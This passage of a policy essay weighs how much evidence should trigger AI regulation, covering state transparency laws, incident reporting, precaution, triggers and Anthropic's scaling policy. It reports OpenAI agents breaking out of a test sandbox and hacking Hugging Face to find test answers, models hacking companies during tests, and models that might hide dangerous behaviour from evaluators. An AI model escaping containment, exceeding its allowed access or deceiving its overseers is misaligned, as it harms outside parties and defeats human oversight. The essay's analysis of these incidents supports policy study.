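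Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani and Dawn Song, another author of the Science article, for discussions. The two papers have a lot in common, but they differ most on what companies should be forced to do. Casper and colleagues would let governments require both internal and independent risk assessments. The Science article would require companies to disclose their safety practices, but it proposes only "incentives" for testing. It does not mention model registration, whistleblowers or comparisons in court. It goes further on safe harbours, since Casper and colleagues would only require developers to state whether they offer one.

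The papers also differ on how far to trust existing research. The Science article recommends that governments focus on marginal risk and develop ways to certify which evidence is credible. Casper and colleagues worry that researchers study what is easy to measure. For example, a model trained not to insult an ethnic group may still associate that group with worse jobs or traits, which is harder to detect. If evidence is scarce because a problem is hard to measure, a government that waits for a measurement of marginal risk before requiring disclosure will keep missing that problem.

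### What governments have enacted

In February 2025 Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against their list of 15 objectives. The EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted another five. The United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted only one, a governance institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents. The comparison is now out of date, and it was premature in listing Brazil's AI bill as enacted. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (May 2026) still described Brazil's framework as a proposal.

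In the EU, developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk or ask it to withdraw the model, so the same regulator that collects the evidence can act on it. South Korea also has requirements for "high-impact" AI systems in critical sectors, which Bengio and colleagues list among the new transparency laws.

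U.S. states have taken the lead. California adopted SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, in September 2025. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act and amended it in March 2026 to match California's law closely, according to IAPP's *The New Frontier*. Illinois passed its own law in July 2026. From 2028, the law will require large developers to have an annual independent audit, according to the law firm Skadden in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). No other U.S. jurisdiction requires one, Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

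Support for this kind of law extends well beyond people who want strict limits on AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Incident reports as evidence

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both near misses and events that caused harm as incidents. Regulators can use reports of both to discover new risks and check whether safeguards work, and insurers can use them to estimate risks.

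The Hugging Face incident shows why the wording of a reporting law matters. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. It had confined them to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. One of the two models involved was unreleased.

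California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer would have to know how dangerous an incident was before it knew whether to report it, even though reports are meant to help people find that out.

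California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. California's attorney general later subpoenaed the company as part of a wider inquiry, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

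*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This is probably the best evidence so far that companies hold important information without looking for it. It also shows that voluntary disclosure can work, but those firms started looking only after a competitor's public embarrassment. A legal duty would make such searches routine.

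GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of serious cases, and a trial of safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. Safe harbours are in tension with the 7D effect, because Casper and colleagues want companies to fear what their documents might reveal in court, while GovAI worries that this fear will keep them from reporting. Nobody yet knows which approach would get franker reports from AI developers. A legislature could try to combine them by protecting the report while leaving the underlying records available to people who sue.

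Even a well-designed duty on frontier developers would miss some dangers. Matias and Zhang describe a University of Toronto experiment with a worm that ran on publicly downloadable models and adapted as it spread between devices. Developers of such models often cannot see how people use them, so governments would also need reports from victims and independent security researchers.

### Burden and the slippery slope

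Casper and colleagues respond to complaints about cost by noting that bans are usually far more expensive than process rules. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised some of the most demanding measures on the list, such as risk assessments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly says that much of SB 53 writes into law what major companies already claim to do.

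This is a good answer for a handful of very rich companies, but a weaker one for the EU's rules on "high-risk" AI, which also cover recruitment, insurance and medical devices, among other areas. Those rules are largely about process, including risk management, documentation and record-keeping, yet Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers them excessive. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Casper and colleagues call the risk that some companies will do unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". That may be true of registering a model, but it is much less obvious for all 15 duties together.

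Some critics also fear that governments will use the information to justify tighter rules and lawsuits. Casper and colleagues agree this could happen, but only if policymakers find the evidence persuasive. They see no reason to keep people in a democracy from learning about what they consume.

That reply assumes the information gives a fair picture. Most of the 15 duties produce evidence of danger, and probably only the monitoring reports would contain much about benefits. Companies also have good reason to expect further rules. Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) support SB 53 in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, but write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

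### Paperwork without knowledge

The $1 million test in the invented example always found the flaw. If it caught a real flaw only half the time, the average cost would rise from $1.5 million to $3.75 million, still less than the $5 million cost of doing nothing. If it caught fewer than about 22% of real flaws, the government would do better not to require it. A disclosure law can fail in the same way if the disclosures reveal too little.

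The state laws are weak on this point. According to Arnold and Llerena, an incident report has to contain little more than a date and a short summary. After the Hugging Face incident, Stephen Casper, lead author of the paper with the 15 objectives, asked how hard the sandbox had been to escape, what instructions the agents had received, and how much effort it took to stop them. A short summary might answer none of these questions. Some state laws also restrict what an agency may share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use, so an Illinois agency could be unable to pass a warning to federal security officials who needed it.

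Governments also need people who can read the reports. The EU's AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has asked for 38 more. The group Pour Demain judged the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as noted in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

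In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that separate state schemes would probably produce inconsistent data that nobody could combine. The three states have avoided part of this problem by sharing one definition of a critical safety incident, but the gap in that definition now affects all three. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to assess in detail how the new transparency laws would affect risk management. The Hugging Face incident has since given the states a fairly clear reason to widen their definition.

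### Study as a way to delay

A government can also commission reports to avoid making a decision. Casper and colleagues do not say how much evidence would justify a substantive rule, so the list of 15 objectives is open to the same abuse they feared from the 2024 milestones. A government could adopt all 15, receive alarming reports for years and still delay substantive rules by claiming to be learning.

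Legislators can make this harder by setting a date to review the information they have received, and by giving a regulator the power to act on it, as the EU has done. They also need the information soon enough to use it. Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, and by then developers will probably have replaced the models that worried its legislators. Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve, and a law that only produces evidence offers little protection against a disaster that happens before the evidence is available.

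## The case for acting before the evidence is complete

Some harms cannot be undone, and for some of these, the first conclusive evidence of the risk would be the harm itself. If AI helped someone make and release a contagious virus, withdrawing the model afterwards would not stop the virus from spreading. People who favour early action therefore want to restrict frontier models while researchers still disagree about how dangerous the models are.

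Their reasoning follows the precautionary principle, which governments endorsed for environmental policy in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This version is fairly mild because it rules out one excuse for delay but doesn't specify how much evidence a measure needs. Stronger versions require anyone who introduces a technology to show that it is safe.

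Evidence about AI risks could also get worse over time. Unlike a chemical, a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. In Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits of developers, warns that models become harder to oversee as they become more powerful. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks that unless companies slow down while their models are at around human level, they will more likely than not build superintelligent machines that are misaligned and able to hide it. His estimate is as hard to check as any other probability of catastrophe, but if such machines could hide their aims, test results would look reassuring until it was too late.

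### The cost of being wrong

The philosopher Richard Rudner's 1953 paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* makes the classic argument for adjusting the standard of proof. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

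Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 3% is accepting the claim that the probability is 3%, and has to decide whether the evidence for that claim is good enough.

Heather Douglas, who revived the argument in 2000, showed that such decisions begin well before anyone calculates a probability. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline. Calling a borderline slide cancerous makes needless regulation more likely, while calling it benign makes human exposure to dioxin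 more likely.

AI evaluators face similar choices. Suppose a novice uses a model to write a plan for growing a virus, and one step in the plan is vague. An evaluator has to decide whether the plan would probably work. If she decides it would, the developer may add safeguards that also block legitimate biologists, and if she decides it wouldn't, the developer may release a dangerous model. Some developers added safeguards in 2025 without proof that their models were dangerous, treating the failure to show that the models were safe as sufficient reason to act.

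According to Douglas, values can help decide how much evidence is enough, but they cannot replace it. A researcher who fears a disaster should therefore not report a stronger result than she found.

Inductive risk is a good reason not to use one evidentiary standard for every policy. A ban needs stronger evidence than a duty to register a model. But this does not show that the standard for AI should be low. Wrongly banning a useful model is also an error, and someone who thinks that error would be very harmful can use Rudner's reasoning to demand more evidence.

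### What late action can still achieve

A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to act early. Suppose that an AI risk, if it is real, will cause a loss of 100, and that acting early would avert 50 of that loss but cause a loss of 1 whether or not the risk is real. If the government would learn nothing by waiting and could not act later, early action is worthwhile when the probability that the risk is real is above 2%, because 50 times that probability is then more than 1.

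Now suppose that waiting a year would reveal whether the risk is real, and that late action would also cost 1 but avert only 40. Let *p* be the probability that the risk is real. A government that acts early spends 1 either way and loses 50 if the risk is real, so its expected cost is 1 + 50*p*. A government that waits spends 1 and loses 60 if the risk is real, and spends and loses nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is 61*p*. Early action has the lower expected cost when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

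| What happens if the government waits | Act early if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| It learns nothing and can no longer act | 2% |
| It learns the truth and can still avert 10 | about 2.4% |
| It learns the truth and can still avert 40 | about 9% |
| It learns the truth and can still avert 49 | 50% |

An official who puts the probability at 5% should act early if late action would avert only 10, but should wait if it would avert 40. Two officials who agree about the probability can therefore disagree about the policy. Officials who put the probability at 3% and 8% would both act early in the first case and both wait in the second, because the threshold for acting early is 2.4% in the first and 9% in the second. Much of the dispute about early action is about how much a government could still do once it knew the truth.

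The threshold also depends on how reliably waiting would reveal a danger. If late action would avert 40 but waiting a year would reveal a real danger only half the time, the threshold drops from about 9% to about 3.3%. Models might hide dangerous behaviour from evaluators, which is therefore a reason to act at a lower probability of danger.

Late action works much better against some AI risks than others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within minutes, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. A law against voice-cloning fraud would still prevent most future fraud if it came three years late, while a law about a system that had already escaped human control might achieve nothing.

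People also disagree about how much time governments will have to respond. Kapoor and colleagues expect society to change slowly even as AI improves quickly, which would give governments time. Wiblin thinks companies may fully automate AI research as soon as 2027, and that this would make it much faster. If so, a year's delay would do far more harm than if Kapoor and colleagues are right.

### Whether waiting teaches anything

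The worked example assumes that a government learns by waiting. Economists have modeled this assumption and reached opposite conclusions about how fast people should adopt AI.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, and some of the sectors that have switched would then be unable to switch back. At first nobody knows whether it will, but each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If people initially put the chance that the technology is disastrous at 10%, and a disaster would take ten years to arrive on average, then after ten years without one they should lower their estimate to about 4%.

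A sector should switch to a new technology when the extra output outweighs the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is larger when a disaster is more likely, when the sector would find it harder to switch back, and when the technology could do more damage there. The safest sectors should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as people become more confident. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption starts slowly and speeds up later.

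Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. This happens when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's capabilities. Faster progress then makes a disaster worse. It also puts more of the benefits in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. If a regulator cannot tax each sector separately, banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen may still help.

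These results depend on the assumption that people learn at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and assumes instead that harm becomes visible only when people use AI, and that they are more likely to notice it the more widely they use AI.

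An invented example shows how much learning from adoption can matter. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 35% chance that it also does damage of 3 in each period. Using it for one period would produce an average loss of 0.05, so people should not adopt it if they could learn nothing from doing so. But suppose full adoption in the first period would reveal any harm, and people could then stop. They would still lose 0.05 on average in the first period, but they would gain 0.65 on average in the second, because there is a 65% chance that AI is harmless and they keep using it. Adoption would therefore leave them 0.60 better off on average, even though they expected the technology to do net harm.

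If they could not reverse the adoption, full adoption would lose 0.10 over the two periods. Adopting at half scale would still gain 0.10, because a quiet first period would make them confident enough to expand. Gans compares the result with how fast people should adopt AI in the first period if they could learn nothing. In the table, optimists are people who expect, before learning anything, that the benefits will exceed the harm, and pessimists expect the reverse.

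| How people learn about harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| By testing, as time passes | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; no change for pessimists |

Both papers discuss schools. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that once pupils use chatbots, a school may be unable to go back even if pupils turn out to be learning less. Gans argues that a laboratory can detect only a chatbot's direct effects and may miss how pupils' habits change over several years, when easier cheating could discourage them but better personal tuition could help them. Both points are plausible, and together they describe the hardest situation for a regulator, in which the harm is difficult to reverse and difficult to discover without taking the risk.

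Neither paper measures how quickly people learn about real AI harms, so neither can settle how fast AI as a whole should spread. They are more useful for individual risks. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for delay fits biological misuse well, because researchers can study it safely through uplift studies and a pandemic is irreversible. Gans's argument fits recruitment tools better, because their bias may show only when many employers use them, and an employer can stop using them. The Hugging Face incident fits neither model neatly. OpenAI was learning about its agents in a test, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume people can, but the harm reached beyond the test.

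In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning. They study a company that may know more than the regulator and doesn't bear all the harm it causes. Under their solution, an adaptive speed limit, the regulator caps how much the company may scale up its technology in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. In their model, this rule gives society the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately learns. Of the rules with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

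The speed limit is an attractive compromise, but the regulator has to start with its own estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful. That estimate is open to the same doubts as other estimates of catastrophe. The model also includes only one company, so it cannot show what happens if a foreign rival ignores the limit.

### How past warnings turned out

Few of the false alarms that opponents of precaution often cite were really false, according to a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner in the 2013 volume of the European Environment Agency's report *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation of an imaginary risk, and judged only four to be false alarms: a feared swine flu epidemic in the United States in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight. Most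 of the others were real risks, subjects on which scientists still disagreed, or alarms that regulators had never acted on.

This is good evidence that people exaggerate how often precaution has been a mistake. It does not show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false, because Hansen and Tickner started from a list of alleged false alarms rather than a sample of all warnings, and so left out the many that were forgotten. The study also appeared in a report meant to draw lessons about precaution, and deciding which risks were real took judgement.

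Ignoring a sound warning can cause serious harm. Public health scientists warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but the United States did not finish phasing it out for ordinary cars until 1996. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* notes that Thomas Midgley, who invented the lead additive, also invented Freon, a refrigerant from a family of chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Governments banned both long after people had come to depend on them.

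The record of AI warnings is short and mixed. The fears about GPT-2 and about deepfakes in the 2024 U.S. election were overstated. OpenAI acted on the GPT-2 warning by releasing the model in stages between February and November 2019, and reported at the end that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The false alarm delayed the full release of one company's model by about nine months, a small harm compared with those in the European study.

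Warnings that AI agents would break out of their restrictions to reach a goal proved correct in July 2026. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, besides entering Hugging Face, OpenAI's agent compromised a customer of Modal, another technology company. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. People had made the break-ins easier in both cases. OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off, and a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. However, the incidents caused nothing like the catastrophe that some of the people who gave these warnings also predict.

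Other warnings are hard to judge right or wrong. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Nobody paused, and no disaster followed within six months, but the letter had not predicted one by then. Successful precautions also make warnings harder to judge, because a disaster that people prevent looks much like one that was never going to happen. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI agents working together could take over the whole internet in six months to a year. This warning at least has a time frame, but he said only that a takeover could happen, so a year without one would not quite prove him wrong.

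### Who has to prove what

A law can specify in advance which side loses when the evidence is unclear. The United States has mostly avoided making that decision by relying on voluntary measures. In September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety, but Associated Press describes it as also voluntary. Members of Congress have since proposed several binding laws, but none has passed.

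The proposals differ most in what the government or the developer would have to show:

| Proposal | What has to happen before the government can stop a model | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Nothing; the developer needs approval before release | The model waits |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The model fails government standards, or the Commerce Secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous | Depends on the standards |
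| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays in use |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge agrees that there is an imminent risk of specified, very serious harm | The model stays in use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident occurs | The model stays in use |

In September 2026, Senator Adam Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that Congress failed on social media by letting companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake with AI. On 3 December he introduced the MONITOR Act, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls a "full-on licensing regime". Under the bill, a developer that could not satisfy the regulator would have to keep its model off the market. The burden on developers would depend on what the regulator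 accepts as proof, and so would the protection for the public, because there would be none if every applicant received a licence.

The bill Anthropic circulated in October would put the burden on the government. CNA reports that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

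Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the bill would not let the government stop a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. But a rival bill from July, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same two figures to define a catastrophic risk. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers Anthropic's bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act but called it "pretty reasonable". One important difference is that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model directly, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, while Anthropic's bill would require the department to persuade a judge.

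The word "imminent" probably matters more than the number of deaths. In the worked example, early action was worth more than late action because it averted more of the loss. A government that can intervene only when a catastrophe is close has to act late, whatever it knew beforehand. That rule is reasonable for a model on a company's own servers, because the company can switch the model off, but it is poor for an open model or an agent that has already copied itself elsewhere.

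The AI Kill Switch Act would delay intervention even longer, letting the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown only after a covered incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that such an incident must happen outside structured testing and involve a system that the company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, prompted the bill but might not be covered by it, because the breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

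The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit. Hashim and colleagues explain that it would let a federal testing centre limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. It would also place government evaluators inside the companies to give the centre up-to-date evidence for setting those limits. Most of the act's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

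Anthropic's position has moved towards precaution since its bill became public. In November Amodei proposed requiring companies to assess risks before training advanced models and to meet safety thresholds before going further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. These thresholds would put more of the burden on developers than a court hearing about imminent danger does.

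### The risks of precaution

Critics reply that precaution can also do harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle contradict themselves. If nobody may do anything that carries an unknown risk of serious harm, governments may not regulate either, because regulation can carry that risk too.

In 1976 the U.S. government acted early on weak evidence about swine flu because the possible loss was enormous, as the precautionary argument recommends. It vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused a small number of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can paralyse people, and officials stopped the programme.

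Precaution can also prevent benefits without anyone noticing the loss. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it seemed that courts might extend liability for them. Patients who would have had a better implant are hard to identify, so they have less influence on a legislature than the victims of a faulty one. The Oman Observer article accepts that a pause on AI may be advisable, but similarly warns that it would delay benefits and that the fears behind it should rest on more than speculation.

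These costs can change the answer in the worked example. If acting early costs 10 instead of 1, because the country loses useful products as well as paying for inspections, the 2% threshold rises to 20%. If waiting a year reveals the truth and late action averts 40, the threshold rises from about 9% to 50% when late action also costs 10. Many opponents of licensing may largely agree with its supporters about the danger but expect licensing to cost far more.

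Amodei opposes a complete pause partly for such reasons, citing the great benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build advanced systems first. If he is right about other countries, a pause would sacrifice much of that benefit and might avert very little risk, since the risk would come from somewhere else. An international agreement would address this objection, but a national law alone would not.

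The arithmetic also becomes unreliable when the possible loss is extreme. If the loss were 10,000, and early action still cost 1 and averted half the loss, a government that could not act later should act at any probability above 0.02%, which nobody can distinguish from zero for an unprecedented catastrophe.

Supporters of precaution can fairly answer that a government can lift a mistaken restriction but cannot reverse a pandemic. This is a strong reason to prefer restrictions that are easy to lift. But governments can be slow to lift them. In 1977, after saccharin had caused bladder tumours in rats, Congress required warning labels on products containing it. Congress kept the requirement until 2000, by which time researchers had found that the effect did not carry over to humans. An expiry date would force legislators to review the evidence, but it would also give developers a reason to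 put off safety work and wait for the law to lapse.

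## The case for agreeing in advance which findings trigger action

A government unwilling to restrict AI now can still decide what it will do if a particular danger appears. A trigger, also called an if-then commitment, is a finding or measurement that people agree in advance will set off a stated response.

### The parts of a trigger

A riverside town might agree to evacuate when the water reaches a mark on the bridge. The plan specifies a risk (flooding), a measurement (the height of the water), a threshold (the mark), a response (evacuation) and an official who checks the level and gives the order.

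Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach for AI in 2023, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The risk is that a chatbot could replace the expert adviser an amateur would need to make a chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches the threshold if, with its help, someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months could have a substantial chance (say, above 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not even keep the model.

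Measurement is the hardest part. Researchers can't give novices a laboratory and see whether they make a weapon, but they can have novices work on a harmless substitute task, or ask a human expert to play the part of a future model and see where the expert's advice makes a difference. The cheapest and most common method is to ask the model exam questions. These are much easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably safe, but passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by starting the response when tests show that a model is getting close to being dangerous.

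### Agreeing on the response but not the date

The main argument for triggers is that people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. People who expect it soon can accept the agreement because they expect safeguards to follow soon, while those who expect it late or never can accept it because they expect it to require little more than testing.

The earlier invented example, in which a $1 million test shows whether a model needs a $10 million restriction, suggests why both sides might accept such an agreement. An official who puts the chance of a flaw at 5% does best to test first and restrict the model only if the test finds the flaw. One who puts the chance at 80% would restrict the model if there were no test, but also does better to test first, because the expected cost is then $9 million instead of $10 million. Only someone who puts the chance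 above 90% would prefer to skip the test.

The two officials agree because they share a view of how bad the flaw would be and how much the restriction would sacrifice. Without that shared view, they would argue about the trigger instead. Karnofsky concedes this problem for open models, where a risk might justify stronger safeguards on a company's own servers but not a ban on open release, which would sacrifice much larger benefits. He also thinks triggers suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

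In June 2026, without an agreed trigger, the U.S. government used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Zvi Mowshowitz, who criticizes the decision in *AI #173*, writes that Amazon had told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. By his account, the method amounted to asking the model to fix insecure code, and other available models easily found the same weaknesses. Officials said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed the problem, which Mowshowitz considers impossible without making the model worse at programming. With an agreed trigger, people might still have disagreed about the danger, but Anthropic would have known which test it had to pass.

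### From company policies to proposals for government

Karnofsky developed the idea with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic adopted the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own. In 2024 sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. By early 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund.

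The early frameworks differed in how firmly they tied a finding to a response. OpenAI graded risks from "low" to "critical" and said it would deploy a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was "medium" or below. Anthropic defined a series of safety levels, each with stricter requirements than the last. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capabilities but left itself free to choose the safeguards case by case.

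Karnofsky warned in the Carnegie Endowment paper that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large profits. He expected the system to need outside auditors and eventually regulation. California and New York now require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but largely let the companies choose the thresholds.

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a trigger for a newer risk, the automation of AI research. If AI systems did most of the research, new capabilities might arrive faster than anyone could build defences against them. The institute was responding to an open letter in which AI company employees asked for tools to control the pace of such research. The institute wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to draw up guidelines with thresholds for unacceptable risk. If a company crossed a threshold,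 the government would encourage it to move computing power and researchers out of automated AI research and into safety work, society's defences or wider use of existing AI.

This response is much milder than a pause, which should make it easier to agree on. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the proposals, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that any measure should have low costs or clear benefits even if the risk proves small. But the institute does not name a threshold, and it does not think automation currently justifies the response. It also does not ask companies or the government to commit to following the guidelines. It mainly wants them to have a plan before they need one.

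### A threshold Anthropic nearly reached

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it can be to apply a threshold for automated research. Until February 2026, its policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to describe the main risks of the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and explain how it had reduced them.

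On 10 February Anthropic (2026) announced in its log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confirming this was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to report on the risk of sabotage by any clearly more capable model, and it published such a report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore did something close to what crossing the threshold would have required, without declaring that the model had crossed it.

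Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed AI R&D-4. The threshold is now a model that can "compress two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year". Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had previously defined the next threshold up this way. In April Anthropic clarified that this means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough.

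The new threshold is higher and may also be harder to measure. In August 2026, Anthropic's tests suggested that progress had sped up with its Mythos models, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up, according to the Institute for Progress.

Anthropic could reasonably reply that the ability to replace an entry-level researcher was a poor measure of danger, and that its new Risk Reports cover more than the old requirement did. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company changed a threshold because it learned the threshold was badly chosen or because it found it inconvenient.

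### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Version 3.0 also dropped a much larger promise, made in the 2023 policy, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic's safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and puts many of the stricter safeguards among the recommendations. It adds a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had.

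In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that models had approached thresholds without clearly crossing them. It had switched on stronger biological safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, though it could not show that the risk was high either. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results persuaded few people. Meanwhile, the U.S. government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards were also more than any one company could put in place. In a report, RAND had judged the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

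Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, gives his own reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He expects companies to spend a long time in a "grey zone" where they can prove neither safety nor danger. He argues that a company that paused there would seem to be raising a false alarm while its rivals carried on. Anthropic also had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger a burdensome response.

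He still credits the old policy with a partial success. Anthropic built strong filters against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, which required many departments to cooperate. He believes this would not have happened without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He is not neutral, but his account is plausible. Unlike security against the best state hackers, the filters were affordable, and Anthropic could build them without waiting for anyone else.

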